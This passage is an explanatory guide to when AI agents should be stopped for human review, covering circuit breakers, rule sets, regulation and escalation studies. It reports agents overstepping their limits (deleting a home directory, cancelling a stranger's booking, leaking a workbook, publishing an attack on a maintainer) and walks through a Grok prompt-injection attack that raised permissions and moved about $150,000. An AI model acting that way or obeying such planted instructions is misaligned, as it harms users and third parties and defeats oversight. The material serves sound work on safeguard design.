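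Engineers call the gap between the two values a *deadband*. The International Society of Automation's technical report on alarm design, ISA (2024), covers both deadbands and *delay times*. A delay time makes an alarm wait until a condition has lasted for a set period. This avoids false alarms from brief spikes but adds to d. At $100 a minute, a two-minute delay requires another $200 of margin.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

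Stock exchanges have used tiered triggers for decades and publish the rules in full. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advisers from trading and investment firms, explains their triggers. These depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen from the previous day's close.

| Fall | What happens |
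|---|---|
| 7% | All US share trading halts for 15 minutes, at most once a day, and only if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day, at whatever time the fall comes |

The 15-minute halt gives thousands of investors time to think, and then trading restarts without a reviewer's decision, whereas a held refund waits until a person decides.

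The 7% trigger fired four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | -8.01% | -7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | -9.58% | -9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | -12.18% | -12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | -9.83% | -5.2% |

Software halted more than 9,000 securities, but the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps, which is r(d + t) with a response time of one minute.

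The exchanges have had trouble choosing the thresholds. In 1988 they set them at 250 and 400 points on the Dow Jones index, then equal to falls of 12% and 19%. The index grew much faster than the thresholds. When a breaker first fired, on 27 October 1997, the 350 points then required was a fall of only 4.54%, which had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. A fixed limit of $10,000 would become outdated in the same way if the shop's sales doubled.

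The tiers were also too close together that day. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index had hit the next threshold, which closed the market for the day. The following year, the exchanges changed the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. A 10% fall would not have halted trading either, because the 10% trigger didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. The present levels date from 2012.

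### Does a known threshold attract the market?

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it within days. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts on 4 and 7 January failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. One explanation is the *magnet effect*, in which investors who expect a halt sell before trading stops, pushing prices towards the threshold and making the halt more likely.

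*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the market with a breaker, volatility rises sharply and trading surges as prices near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a similar result with a different model, and finds that this effect is weaker if the halt depends on volatility instead of the price level.

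Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at stocks hitting their own daily price ceilings during a market collapse. The pull of those ceilings grew six-fold when the market index came within 3% of its breaker, but this result comes from a small group of stocks and only one of the measures used. This kind of evidence is also hard to interpret, because prices that are falling fast on bad news will speed towards a threshold whether or not anyone fears a halt.

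The March 2020 halts provide some evidence to the contrary. The MWCB Working Group points out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%. On the halt days it fell past 7% after trading resumed but never reached 13%, so prices did not seem tied to either threshold. The group therefore rejected a 2016 proposal, prompted partly by China's experience, to move the first trigger back to 10%. Research by WFE, the exchanges' global trade association, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to sell. Both bodies represent exchanges, which run the breakers.

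The four halts in 2020 provide little evidence about the magnet effect. Three of them came within six minutes of the opening, after index futures had hit their own limit overnight, and the halt on 16 March came one second after the opening. Investors had hardly any time to watch prices approach the threshold. Only 18 March, when prices slid for about two hours, offers a reasonable test, and one afternoon isn't enough to settle the question. A separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that the halts raised volatility just after trading resumed but also brought buyers back to the worst-hit stocks. A breaker could therefore draw prices towards its threshold and still help the market somewhat after the halt.

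The effect depends on people who know the threshold and stand to lose when it fires. Heng's agents had no such stake, and they issued fewer commands rather than more when they could see the count. The shop's customers do have a stake. If word spread that refunds stop at $10,000 a day, they would file their claims early in the morning, and a thief who knew about the $200 trigger would ask for $195. The shop can keep its exact thresholds private and add a trigger on how fast refunds are rising, which is harder to avoid without slowing down.

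## Which events should stop an agent however confident it is?

A thief can stay under a $200 review threshold by asking for a $195 refund, but asking for less doesn't get around a rule that holds for review any refund to a card not used for the order. Event triggers like this one waste a review whenever the agent was right, so a designer needs a reason for each one.

### Why not rely on confidence?

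The clearest reason to stop a confident agent is that its action could cause a loss nobody can undo. Suppose the refund agent can also delete customer records, and losing the order history would cost the shop $100,000. If a review costs $4, then under the cost rule, the agent could delete records without one only if it were more than 99.996% sure.

No shop can check a figure like that. By a standard rule of thumb, if n cases in a row contain no mistake, the true error rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the agent errs less than once in 25,000 deletions would therefore take 75,000 deletions without a mistake, and the shop might need only ten deletions a year.

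Human review can prevent wrongful deletions even when the reviewer is fallible. The earlier formula never set the threshold above the reviewer's own accuracy, but it doesn't apply here because it let the reviewer's answer replace the agent's and treated all the reviewer's mistakes as equally bad. When a reviewer must approve each deletion, a wrongful refusal leaves the records in place, and the deletion can be tried again later. A wrongful deletion requires mistakes by both the agent and the reviewer. If 2% of the agent's proposed deletions are wrong and reviewers catch four in five of those, wrongful deletions fall to 0.4% of proposals.

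Confidence is also least reliable in rare cases, because there are few past cases to check it against. An agent that has processed 10,000 ordinary refunds may have handled only three in which the product injured someone. Its record on ordinary refunds is weak evidence of how reliable its confidence is in injury cases.

Some decisions need a human even when the agent would get them right. If the shop turns down a customer who is threatening to sue, a person has to be able to explain the refusal and take responsibility for it, because an agent can't be held accountable.

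### The main kinds of event

Real incidents are a better guide here than invented ones. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, examined nine of them. They propose that a company running an agent should put down a deposit and pay the user if the agent breaks a promised rule. Money depends on the verdict, so a program must be able to check each rule against a record of what the agent did. They wrote five such rules:

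- Destructive actions need prior permission.
- Actions stay within a set scope.
- Payments go to approved merchants and stay under a cap.
- Data goes only to permitted recipients.
- Counts, totals and repeated calls stay within limits.

For *irreversible actions*, the shop should hold any action on a list of those it can't undo by itself. People have to write the list because software often can't predict what an action will destroy. In July 2026 an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, got the location of a folder wrong and ran a command that deletes the user's home directory. Hua and colleagues point out that a rule can require approval for that exact command but doesn't identify which files it will delete. A reviewer who sees only the command may not know which files those are either.

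This rule is hard to apply to payments. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, treats the reversal of a completed payment as a business process rather than a technical rollback. By that definition, every refund is irreversible, and a gate on all of them would bring back the 5% review burden. The usual compromise is a cap on payment size, which would have stopped an agent called Lobstar Wilde from sending about $450,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Sometimes the designer can make the action reversible instead. If deleted records stay in a bin for 30 days, only emptying the bin needs a gate.

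An agent *leaves its authorised scope* when it takes an action that is possible but that nobody asked for. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place. It cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and couldn't restore it. A suitable rule would let the agent change only its own user's bookings.

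Such a rule should specify the operation as well as the place. OpenAI agents left messages for one another in a software repository meant for downloads. Hua and colleagues note that a list of permitted destinations would not have caught this, because the repository was on the list. A rule that allowed agents only to read from the repository could have caught it.

The rule for *sending data outside* is to hold any message or file addressed to a recipient who isn't on an approved list. During training, another OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting site because its collaborators couldn't open the local copy. An agent that is trying to help its collaborators has little reason to doubt itself, so a confidence threshold probably wouldn't have stopped the upload.

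*Changes of permission* should stop an agent because they can disable the other rules. Hua and colleagues describe an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker first sent the wallet a membership token that raised Grok's permissions, then had Grok decode a Morse-code message containing a payment instruction. Grok passed the instruction to a second bot, which sent the attacker about $150,000. A human check on the permission change would have come before any money moved. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* raises the same concern about a single agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments, and says nobody should be able to request, approve and execute a payment alone.

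*Loops and exhausted budgets* are thresholds on a count, but they belong here because they apply however confident the agent is. A stuck agent may be sure every time that the next attempt will work. A rule stops it after three identical calls, or when it has used up its step budget. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) likewise recommends circuit breakers that halt autonomous agents when they violate a threshold. The person who gets the case needs to see what the agent has already tried, because just pressing "continue" restarts the loop.

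The last kind is *a supervisor who has gone away*. The agent may be doing nothing unusual, but the person who was supposed to step in can't. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a trigger for this called Watch Mode. ChatGPT agent could operate a web browser for the user. When it entered a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, Watch Mode came on and stayed on for the rest of the task. If the user became inactive or left the conversation, the software paused the agent.

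OpenAI listed Watch Mode as a protection against the agent's own mistakes, harmful requests from users, and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the agent will read. The mechanism is neat because it checks that somebody is there to intervene, which oversight by exception assumes. However, it detects only that the user is present, and a user can keep the window open and scroll now and then without following what the agent is doing. Watch Mode also takes away much of the benefit of having an agent, since the user has to sit there while the agent works.

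### Two published sets of triggers

Designers don't have to start from nothing. A2H, short for Agent-to-Human, is a proposed protocol for agents that need to find the right person and ask them something. In Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, the agent can continue, halt or request a human at each step, and three conditions lead to a request:

- *Ambiguity*: the agent's confidence in its next action is below a set value.
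- *Criticality*: the action has irreversible side effects, such as deleting a database or transferring funds. Designers mark these actions beforehand with the flag REQUIRE_APPROVAL.
- *Resource exhaustion*: the agent is in a loop, or has used its maximum number of reasoning steps without finishing.

The agent then sends one of four kinds of message. When it requests permission, it stops completely until someone answers "allow" or "deny". When it requests clarification by offering a choice between options, or requests missing information such as a file or a password, it pauses only the current thread of work. It doesn't pause any work when it sends a notification.

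Liang and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on a simulated fault in an online checkout service. The agent, which runs on GPT-4, has a fix but can't tell which of two configuration files is in use. Its confidence is below the 0.8 threshold, so it asks an engineer called Bob, who picks the production file. The agent edits that file and prepares to restart the service. The restart command carries the flag, so Bob gets a second message with the changes highlighted, and he approves the restart.

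This is an illustration rather than a test, and it has a gap because the edit to the production file had no flag. The agent asked about the edit only because it was unsure. If it had been confident but wrong, it would have edited the wrong file without asking, and Bob's last chance to notice would have been the restart.

Gartner's advice, which ITmedia (2026) published in Japanese, separates the place of a check from the trigger that sets it off. It gives four places:

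| Where the person checks | What happens | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The agent presents its plan and waits for approval | A wrong action costs more than the delay |
| During the task | The agent stops when it is uncertain and asks for direction | An interruption costs less than redoing the work |
| Before the output leaves | The agent finishes, and a person reviews the result before anyone receives it | The software can reliably hold the output back |
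| After completion | A person reviews a sample of finished cases | The aim is to notice a gradual decline in quality |

The five triggers are low confidence, a sensitive topic, an attempt to go beyond the agent's authority, a large business impact, and random sampling. Sensitive topics include complaints, regulated advice, legal matters and confidential business decisions, and they go to a person however confident the agent seems. Gartner treats an agent's attempt to exceed its authority as a reason for someone to look, so staff should hear about it even if the software blocked it. Business impact covers large sums, important account changes and large volumes of data. Random sampling picks cases regardless of any sign of risk, so it is the only trigger that can find mistakes the other four weren't designed to catch.

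Neither set of triggers is complete. A2H has no separate condition for leaving the authorised scope or sending data outside, so stopping in those cases depends on someone having flagged the action. Gartner has no trigger for loops, and neither set has one for an absent supervisor. Both sets are advice from designers, without measurements of how many bad actions the triggers stop.

### When two rules disagree

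A rule can allow an action, require a person's approval for it, or deny it. SC Media reports that Anthropic's guidance on agents sorts individual actions similarly, as always allowed, needing approval or blocked.

More than one rule often matches the same action, as with the $180 coffee-machine refund to a new card. The safest convention is to apply the strictest matching rule, so deny overrides ask and ask overrides allow.

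Some software, including many firewalls, uses the first rule that matches instead. That works, but the result depends on the order of the list. If the rule allowing refunds up to $200 comes first, the software approves the coffee-machine refund without checking the rule about new cards. Someone who adds an "allow" rule at the top of a long list can switch off several protections without noticing.

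The strictest-rule convention is inconvenient because adding a rule can't create an exception. Suppose a wholesale customer often returns $300 orders and the shop trusts them. A new rule that allows their refunds changes nothing, because the rule about refunds above $200 still matches and is stricter. The shop has to rewrite the $200 rule to exclude that customer.

An agent also needs a default for actions that no rule names. If the default is to allow them, the agent can take any harmful action that the rules' author didn't foresee. If the default is to ask, a human reviews every such action, but reviewers may get a lot of trivial questions at first. Denying them is the safe default that takes the least effort, although the agent will sometimes fail at harmless tasks. *Payment Execution Finality* takes this cautious approach to payments, where software that can't establish its authority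 to pay must not treat that failure as permission.

SafeClaw's *How to Secure AI Agents in Financial Services*, from the maker of a permissions tool, shows how easily denying an action gets confused with requiring approval for it. The tool denies everything until the user writes rules. One sample rule allows transactions under $1,000, in US dollars only, so it wouldn't cover a payment of 900 euros. Another gives "require human approval" as its reason for stopping larger transactions, but its effect is set to "deny". A deny rule by itself refuses the payment without asking anyone, so a shop that copied this file might wrongly expect approval requests.

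### A rule set for the refund agent

The shop might write this:

1. Deny any change to these rules, the payment limits or the agent's own permissions.
2. Deny any change to an order that doesn't belong to the customer who wrote in.
3. Ask before a refund above $200, or one that would take the day's total past $10,000.
4. Ask before a refund to a card that did not pay for the order.
5. Ask before sending a message or file to an address that isn't on the order.
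6. Ask before settling any case labelled "injury" or "legal".
7. Ask before a refund above $50 while nobody is signed in at the refunds desk.
8. Ask after three identical calls, or after 30 steps on one case.
9. Allow looking up orders, replying to the customer, and refunds of $200 or less.

The strictest matching rule wins. The software denies anything that no rule names, and tells the staff.

At eleven at night, a customer asks for a $60 refund on a faulty kettle. The money would go to the original card, and rule 9 allows it. But nobody is at the desk, so rule 7 also applies and the refund waits until morning. If the agent approved refunds all night, it could lose a lot of money to small claims backed by forged photos.

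Another customer wants the same jumper in a larger size instead of a refund. The agent has access to the shipping system, but no rule covers sending out goods, so the software denies the shipment and notifies the staff. If this happens every day, they can add a rule. A default of "allow" would have let the agent send her the jumper, but it would also have let it ship any number of others, because the $10,000 boundary applies only to money.

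The third case goes wrong. A customer wants $45 back on a heater. He writes that it gave his son a nasty surprise and that the family spent the evening in hospital. A small language model that sorts incoming messages by topic labels this one "faulty product", so rule 6 doesn't fire. Rule 9 allows the refund, and the agent pays within seconds. Nobody at the shop learns that a heater hurt a child, and the rest of the batch stays on sale.

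Rule 6 doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, but it does depend on recognising the event. Software can reliably compare two card numbers, which is all rule 4 requires, but rule 6 requires somebody or something to understand what the customer meant. The shop could add a cruder rule that sends every heater refund to a person. That would have caught this case, but it would also hold up refunds for heaters in the wrong colour.

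### What fixed rules get wrong

Hua and colleagues measured both kinds of error for their five rules, using recordings of agents working on three sets of simulated tasks. In the first set, attackers plant instructions for the agent. The second covers customer service for an airline and a shop, and the third covers office work. They applied the rules to finished runs, so the rules weren't triggers, but a gate could apply much the same tests before each action.

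The rules flagged 22 of the 298 runs without a violation, or 7.4%. In 15 of the 22, the cause was information that existed only in free text. One user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the request. The approved list contained only addresses from structured fields, such as a contacts database, so the rule treated the wife as an unknown recipient. Applying rule 5 to the refund agent would cause the same mistake if a customer asked it to send a copy of an invoice to their accountant.

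The other seven came from ambiguous rules. One rule, which required the agent to read a document before sharing it, flagged cases where the user had explicitly told the agent to share the document. Whether those were false alarms depends on the rule's purpose. Three language models had voted on which office runs contained violations, and their majority verdict matched human judgment in 24 of 30 sampled runs, so a few of the "false" alarms may have been right.

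Misses were far more common. In the customer-service tasks, the rules caught 49 of 274 runs that broke a policy, about 18%. Hua and colleagues then gave the customer-service agent a tool for asking permission that stored each answer as a structured record. The rules now caught 164 of the 274, about 60%, and flagged no more of the compliant runs than before.

The rules did much better against planted instructions, catching 94% of successful attacks with one model and 92% with another. These rates probably overstate how well the rules would work in practice, because at least one rule forbade messages containing the specific phishing link used in the test, and a real shop doesn't know a thief's link in advance. This set of tasks, where Hua and colleagues did not add structured records, also produced 16 of the 22 false alarms. Better records might well prevent many of those alarms, but nobody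 has tested that yet.

### Rules that can be checked and rules that fit

The problem with the wife's address is a general one. A rule that a program can check gives the same answer every time, and staff can test it on old cases before relying on it, but it ignores everything that isn't in a data field. A rule like "don't send private information to people who shouldn't have it" fits the situation much better, but somebody has to interpret it.

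A program can't check every boundary. In one of the nine incidents, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published an article attacking him. A program can record that the agent published something but can't decide whether the text is defamatory. The designer can instead require human approval for a broader event, such as publishing anything. A reviewer then judges each post, but harmless posts have to wait too.

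Waiting for a person costs money. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for the language model. He suggests involving a person in cases of suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new counterparties, but not when the agent assembles documents within tight permissions. His criteria are the effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether the action can be reversed, and how uncertain the case is.

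A designer can also record the context in a form field. If the shop's website has a "send a copy to" box, the accountant's address becomes a record that rule 5 can use, and the false alarm disappears. This works for requests that the shop can foresee. For others, a second model can judge the context, as in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but then nobody can predict exactly what it will stop.

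### What do law and regulators require?

A shop can choose most of the events that stop its agent, but for some decisions the law requires a person. The best-known requirement, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, is more about making oversight possible than about specific events. It is binding for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes credit scoring and recruitment but probably not refunds. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. That includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

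That amounts to a duty to make intervention possible. The article names only one kind of action that must wait for approval. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or another physical trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the start dates for the high-risk duties have moved to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

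Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and comes closer to an event trigger. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful if a contract requires them, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a specific law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. An agent that makes such decisions therefore needs a rule that passes the case to a human whenever the customer asks for one.

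Refusing an $80 refund probably isn't significant enough, although a customer with a legal right to the money could argue that the refusal has a legal effect. Refusing a loan clearly is, and a loan refusal led to the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores, and lenders decided whom to lend to. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

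The judgment matters for anyone who puts a person at the end of an automated process. Suppose an agent gives each customer a fraud score, and staff formally refuse credit to everyone with a high one. A court could well decide that the score determined the refusals, especially if staff approved them without reading them, as reviewers commonly do.

Singapore has published more specifically about agents, though less of it is binding. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, recommends that organisations limit an agent's permissions in advance and design for meaningful human oversight. It applies to all sectors, and Claw Times describes it as non-binding.

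The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They set out what supervisors expect of all financial institutions, for all forms of AI. MAS guidelines are not law and ignoring one isn't an offence, but it can count against an institution when MAS assesses its risks. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that the expectations start in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028. Those on human oversight come in the second stage, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026).

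Financial institutions are expected to match their controls to the risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) lists credit decisions and insurance underwriting as uses that need stricter controls, and includes the system's autonomy among the factors to assess. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether further guidance on AI agents is needed.

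The most detailed Singaporean text is also the least binding. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial companies, including HSBC, Mastercard and Visa, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers agents that act by themselves; Fintech News Singapore's examples are starting payments, placing trades, approving credit and settling insurance claims. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it isn't an indication of future rules.

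SAFR checks each of the agent's decisions before execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the software first confirms which registered agent is proposing the action. It then compares the action with a rulebook, which the institution fills from regulations, its own policies, product rules and the customer's instructions. The result goes into a tamper-evident log.

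PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes four possible results: automatic execution, execution with a flag for later review, a pause for human approval, and refusal. The flag adds a fourth option to allow, ask and deny, and in practice it works as an alarm. The refund agent could use it for payments between $150 and $200, which are too common to hold but worth reviewing at the end of the day.

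SAFR assumes that the institution knows which agent it is dealing with. Identifying the agent is much harder when it belongs to a customer. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, and that MAS is planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol to make such access safe. For now, the head of MAS has urged people not to give agents their account details.

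## Can an agent be relied on to stop and ask?

Software can hold a $230 refund without the agent's help, because it only has to compare the amount with a limit. Other triggers depend on the agent. If a customer's message could mean two things, or a photo doesn't quite match the complaint, probably no fixed rule will catch it, and a person hears about the case only if the agent stops and asks.

### When do models hand over a decision?

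DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks for which they had records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction, with one sentence of reasoning. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate. The prompt also included a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared escalation rates across cases of different predictability, fitted a straight line for each model, and read off the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time:

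| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means the line never fell to half, so the model would be expected to hand over most cases even if its predictions were always right. Model size didn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

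At the refund shop, the cost rule sets the threshold at 95%. A model that behaved like GPT-5-mini would usually pay an $80 refund that had only a 60% chance of being right, accepting an expected loss of $32 to save a $4 review. A model that behaved like Mixtral would send most refunds to the desk for review, so the shop would gain little from having an agent.

The prompts in this experiment didn't mention the cost of an error or a review, so neither model was making a mistake. The table shows what each model does by default. If a shop replaces one model with another and changes nothing else, its review queue could empty or overflow.

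The subject of a case can also matter more than its difficulty. On a fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, the six models escalated at least 68% of the time, with or without the hint.

### Do models know how accurate they are?

To infer each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and measured how often the model escalated. For example, if a model escalated 30% of loan cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint gave its accuracy as 90%, they inferred that its implicit estimate was 90%. They then compared that estimate with its actual accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%).

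GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%. But the estimate was 38 points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment, so no single cut-off would suit both.

The measure is indirect because no model stated its confidence. Without the hint, the prompt doesn't mention how often such predictions fail, so a model might escalate less for that reason rather than because it overrates itself. The 66% is therefore weaker evidence than the differences between models in the table.

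### Does it help to state the costs?

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%. They also tried allowing more reasoning before the answer. The scores show how often each model's choice matched the cost rule:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
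| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so its score didn't improve. Stating the costs alone hardly helped it either. With both, it had the relevant numbers and enough room to work with them, but it still made the wrong choice about one time in five. (The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.)

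Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalated if the result was above 1. For example, if the hint gives 91% and an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the model should escalate because 9% × 20 = 1.8. After this training, the model chose correctly in almost every case, including on the film task, which the researchers had left out of the training.

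But without the hint, the score fell from 100% to about 84%. The model still did the sum correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. That hardly mattered when an error cost 50 times as much as a review, because the threshold was then 98% and any figure in that range led to escalation. When an error cost four times as much, the threshold was 75%, at the bottom of the range, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

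The training had taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. With the shop's threshold of 95%, a made-up figure of 80% for every refund would send them all to the staff, including those the agent could safely handle. Real refunds don't come with a probability, so the shop would have to supply one, perhaps from its records of how often the agent had been right about that type of product.

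### Can software spot the right moment?

The models in that experiment answered one question at a time. An agent partway through a long task may get into trouble gradually, without reaching an obvious decision point, so some designers would rather have software watch for signs of trouble. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested several such triggers on the record of a Claude agent that took 56 actions to fix a bug in an astronomy program.

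One set of triggers used software to score emotions such as frustration and confusion from 0 to 1, as if the agent were a human developer. A frustration score of 0.7 was the threshold for a pause. Other triggers checked for repeated failures or wording that suggested the agent was repeating itself without making progress, and another used a separate language model to judge whether to step in.

In all five runs that Modgil examined, the frustration score passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st actions, reached its maximum, and stayed above 0.7 to the end. The emotion triggers fired on roughly 39% to 83% of all actions, depending on the run and the trigger. A reviewer who gets an alarm at nearly every step after the 20th can't tell from the alarms which step needs attention.

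Modgil first blamed the agents, which seemed never to recover from a setback as a person would. A correction in the second version of the paper withdraws that explanation. None of the software's rules could lower the frustration score, and its gradual decay never ran, so the score could only rise, even though the agents' language suggested recovery on 21 of 218 steps. The saturation is therefore evidence about the software, not about agents. It is still a useful warning, because a shop's rolling total of refunds would also only rise if old refunds were never dropped.

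Among the language-model judges, GPT-5.4 mini never called for an intervention, even when it could read the whole run so far. The larger GPT-5.4 flagged almost nothing when it saw only the three previous thoughts, but with the full history it recommended stepping back to reconsider on 32% of actions. A Claude judge recommended this on 6 actions in one test and on 13 in a repeat with the same settings. With that much variation, the test can't show which judge is best.

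It also can't show whether any judge was right, because the three annotators who set the standard disagreed with one another. They labelled the same 56 actions, with the same instructions to flag only exceptional cases. One of them flagged 53 actions at the first attempt and had to start again. In the final labels, they flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was on all three lists, and only six were on two.

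Modgil uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much annotators agree. Alpha is 0 when they agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.047 for whether to step in at a given action, below the common minimum of 0.667 for reliable labels. The annotators also disagreed about whether the agent should pause, reconsider its approach or explain what was unclear.

Three people reviewing one run is too small a sample to show how much reviewers disagree in general. The agent also eventually fixed the bug, so it is debatable whether anyone needed to step in. Even so, "stop when a sensible person would stop you" looks too vague to use as a trigger.

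### Training an agent to ask first

Developers can also train an agent to ask before certain kinds of action. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to get the user's confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests that OpenAI published in July 2025, the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that required it. Two versions of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, scored 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI says the 91.0% is an underestimate because the test recorded many of the failures by mistake.

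The results for critical actions were better. The agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, and a score of 100% is weaker evidence when there are few. By a common rule of thumb, even 300 transactions without a miss would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 1%.

These figures measure *recall*, the share of necessary questions that the agent asked. They don't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would annoy its user but still score 100%. OpenAI wanted the agent to refuse some actions instead of asking about them, and it did worse on these. It refused 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator.

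OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of how often something goes wrong when agents work in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, instructions that tell the agent when it must pause for the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
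|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025, because the older test measured whether the agent requested confirmation when it should have, while the newer one measures whether the task ended badly. An agent that buys the right item without asking fails the older test but may well pass the newer one. The newer tasks are also deliberately difficult, so the 4.3% for transactions, against 100.0% in 2025, doesn't mean that agents have become worse.

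In the table, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, a large effect for written instructions. It made much less difference to GPT-6 Astra, which already made fewer mistakes, and didn't reduce that model's data leaks. Even with the policy, a rate of 4.3% is too high for a shop to rely on the agent's own judgment about payments, although the rate should be lower on ordinary work.

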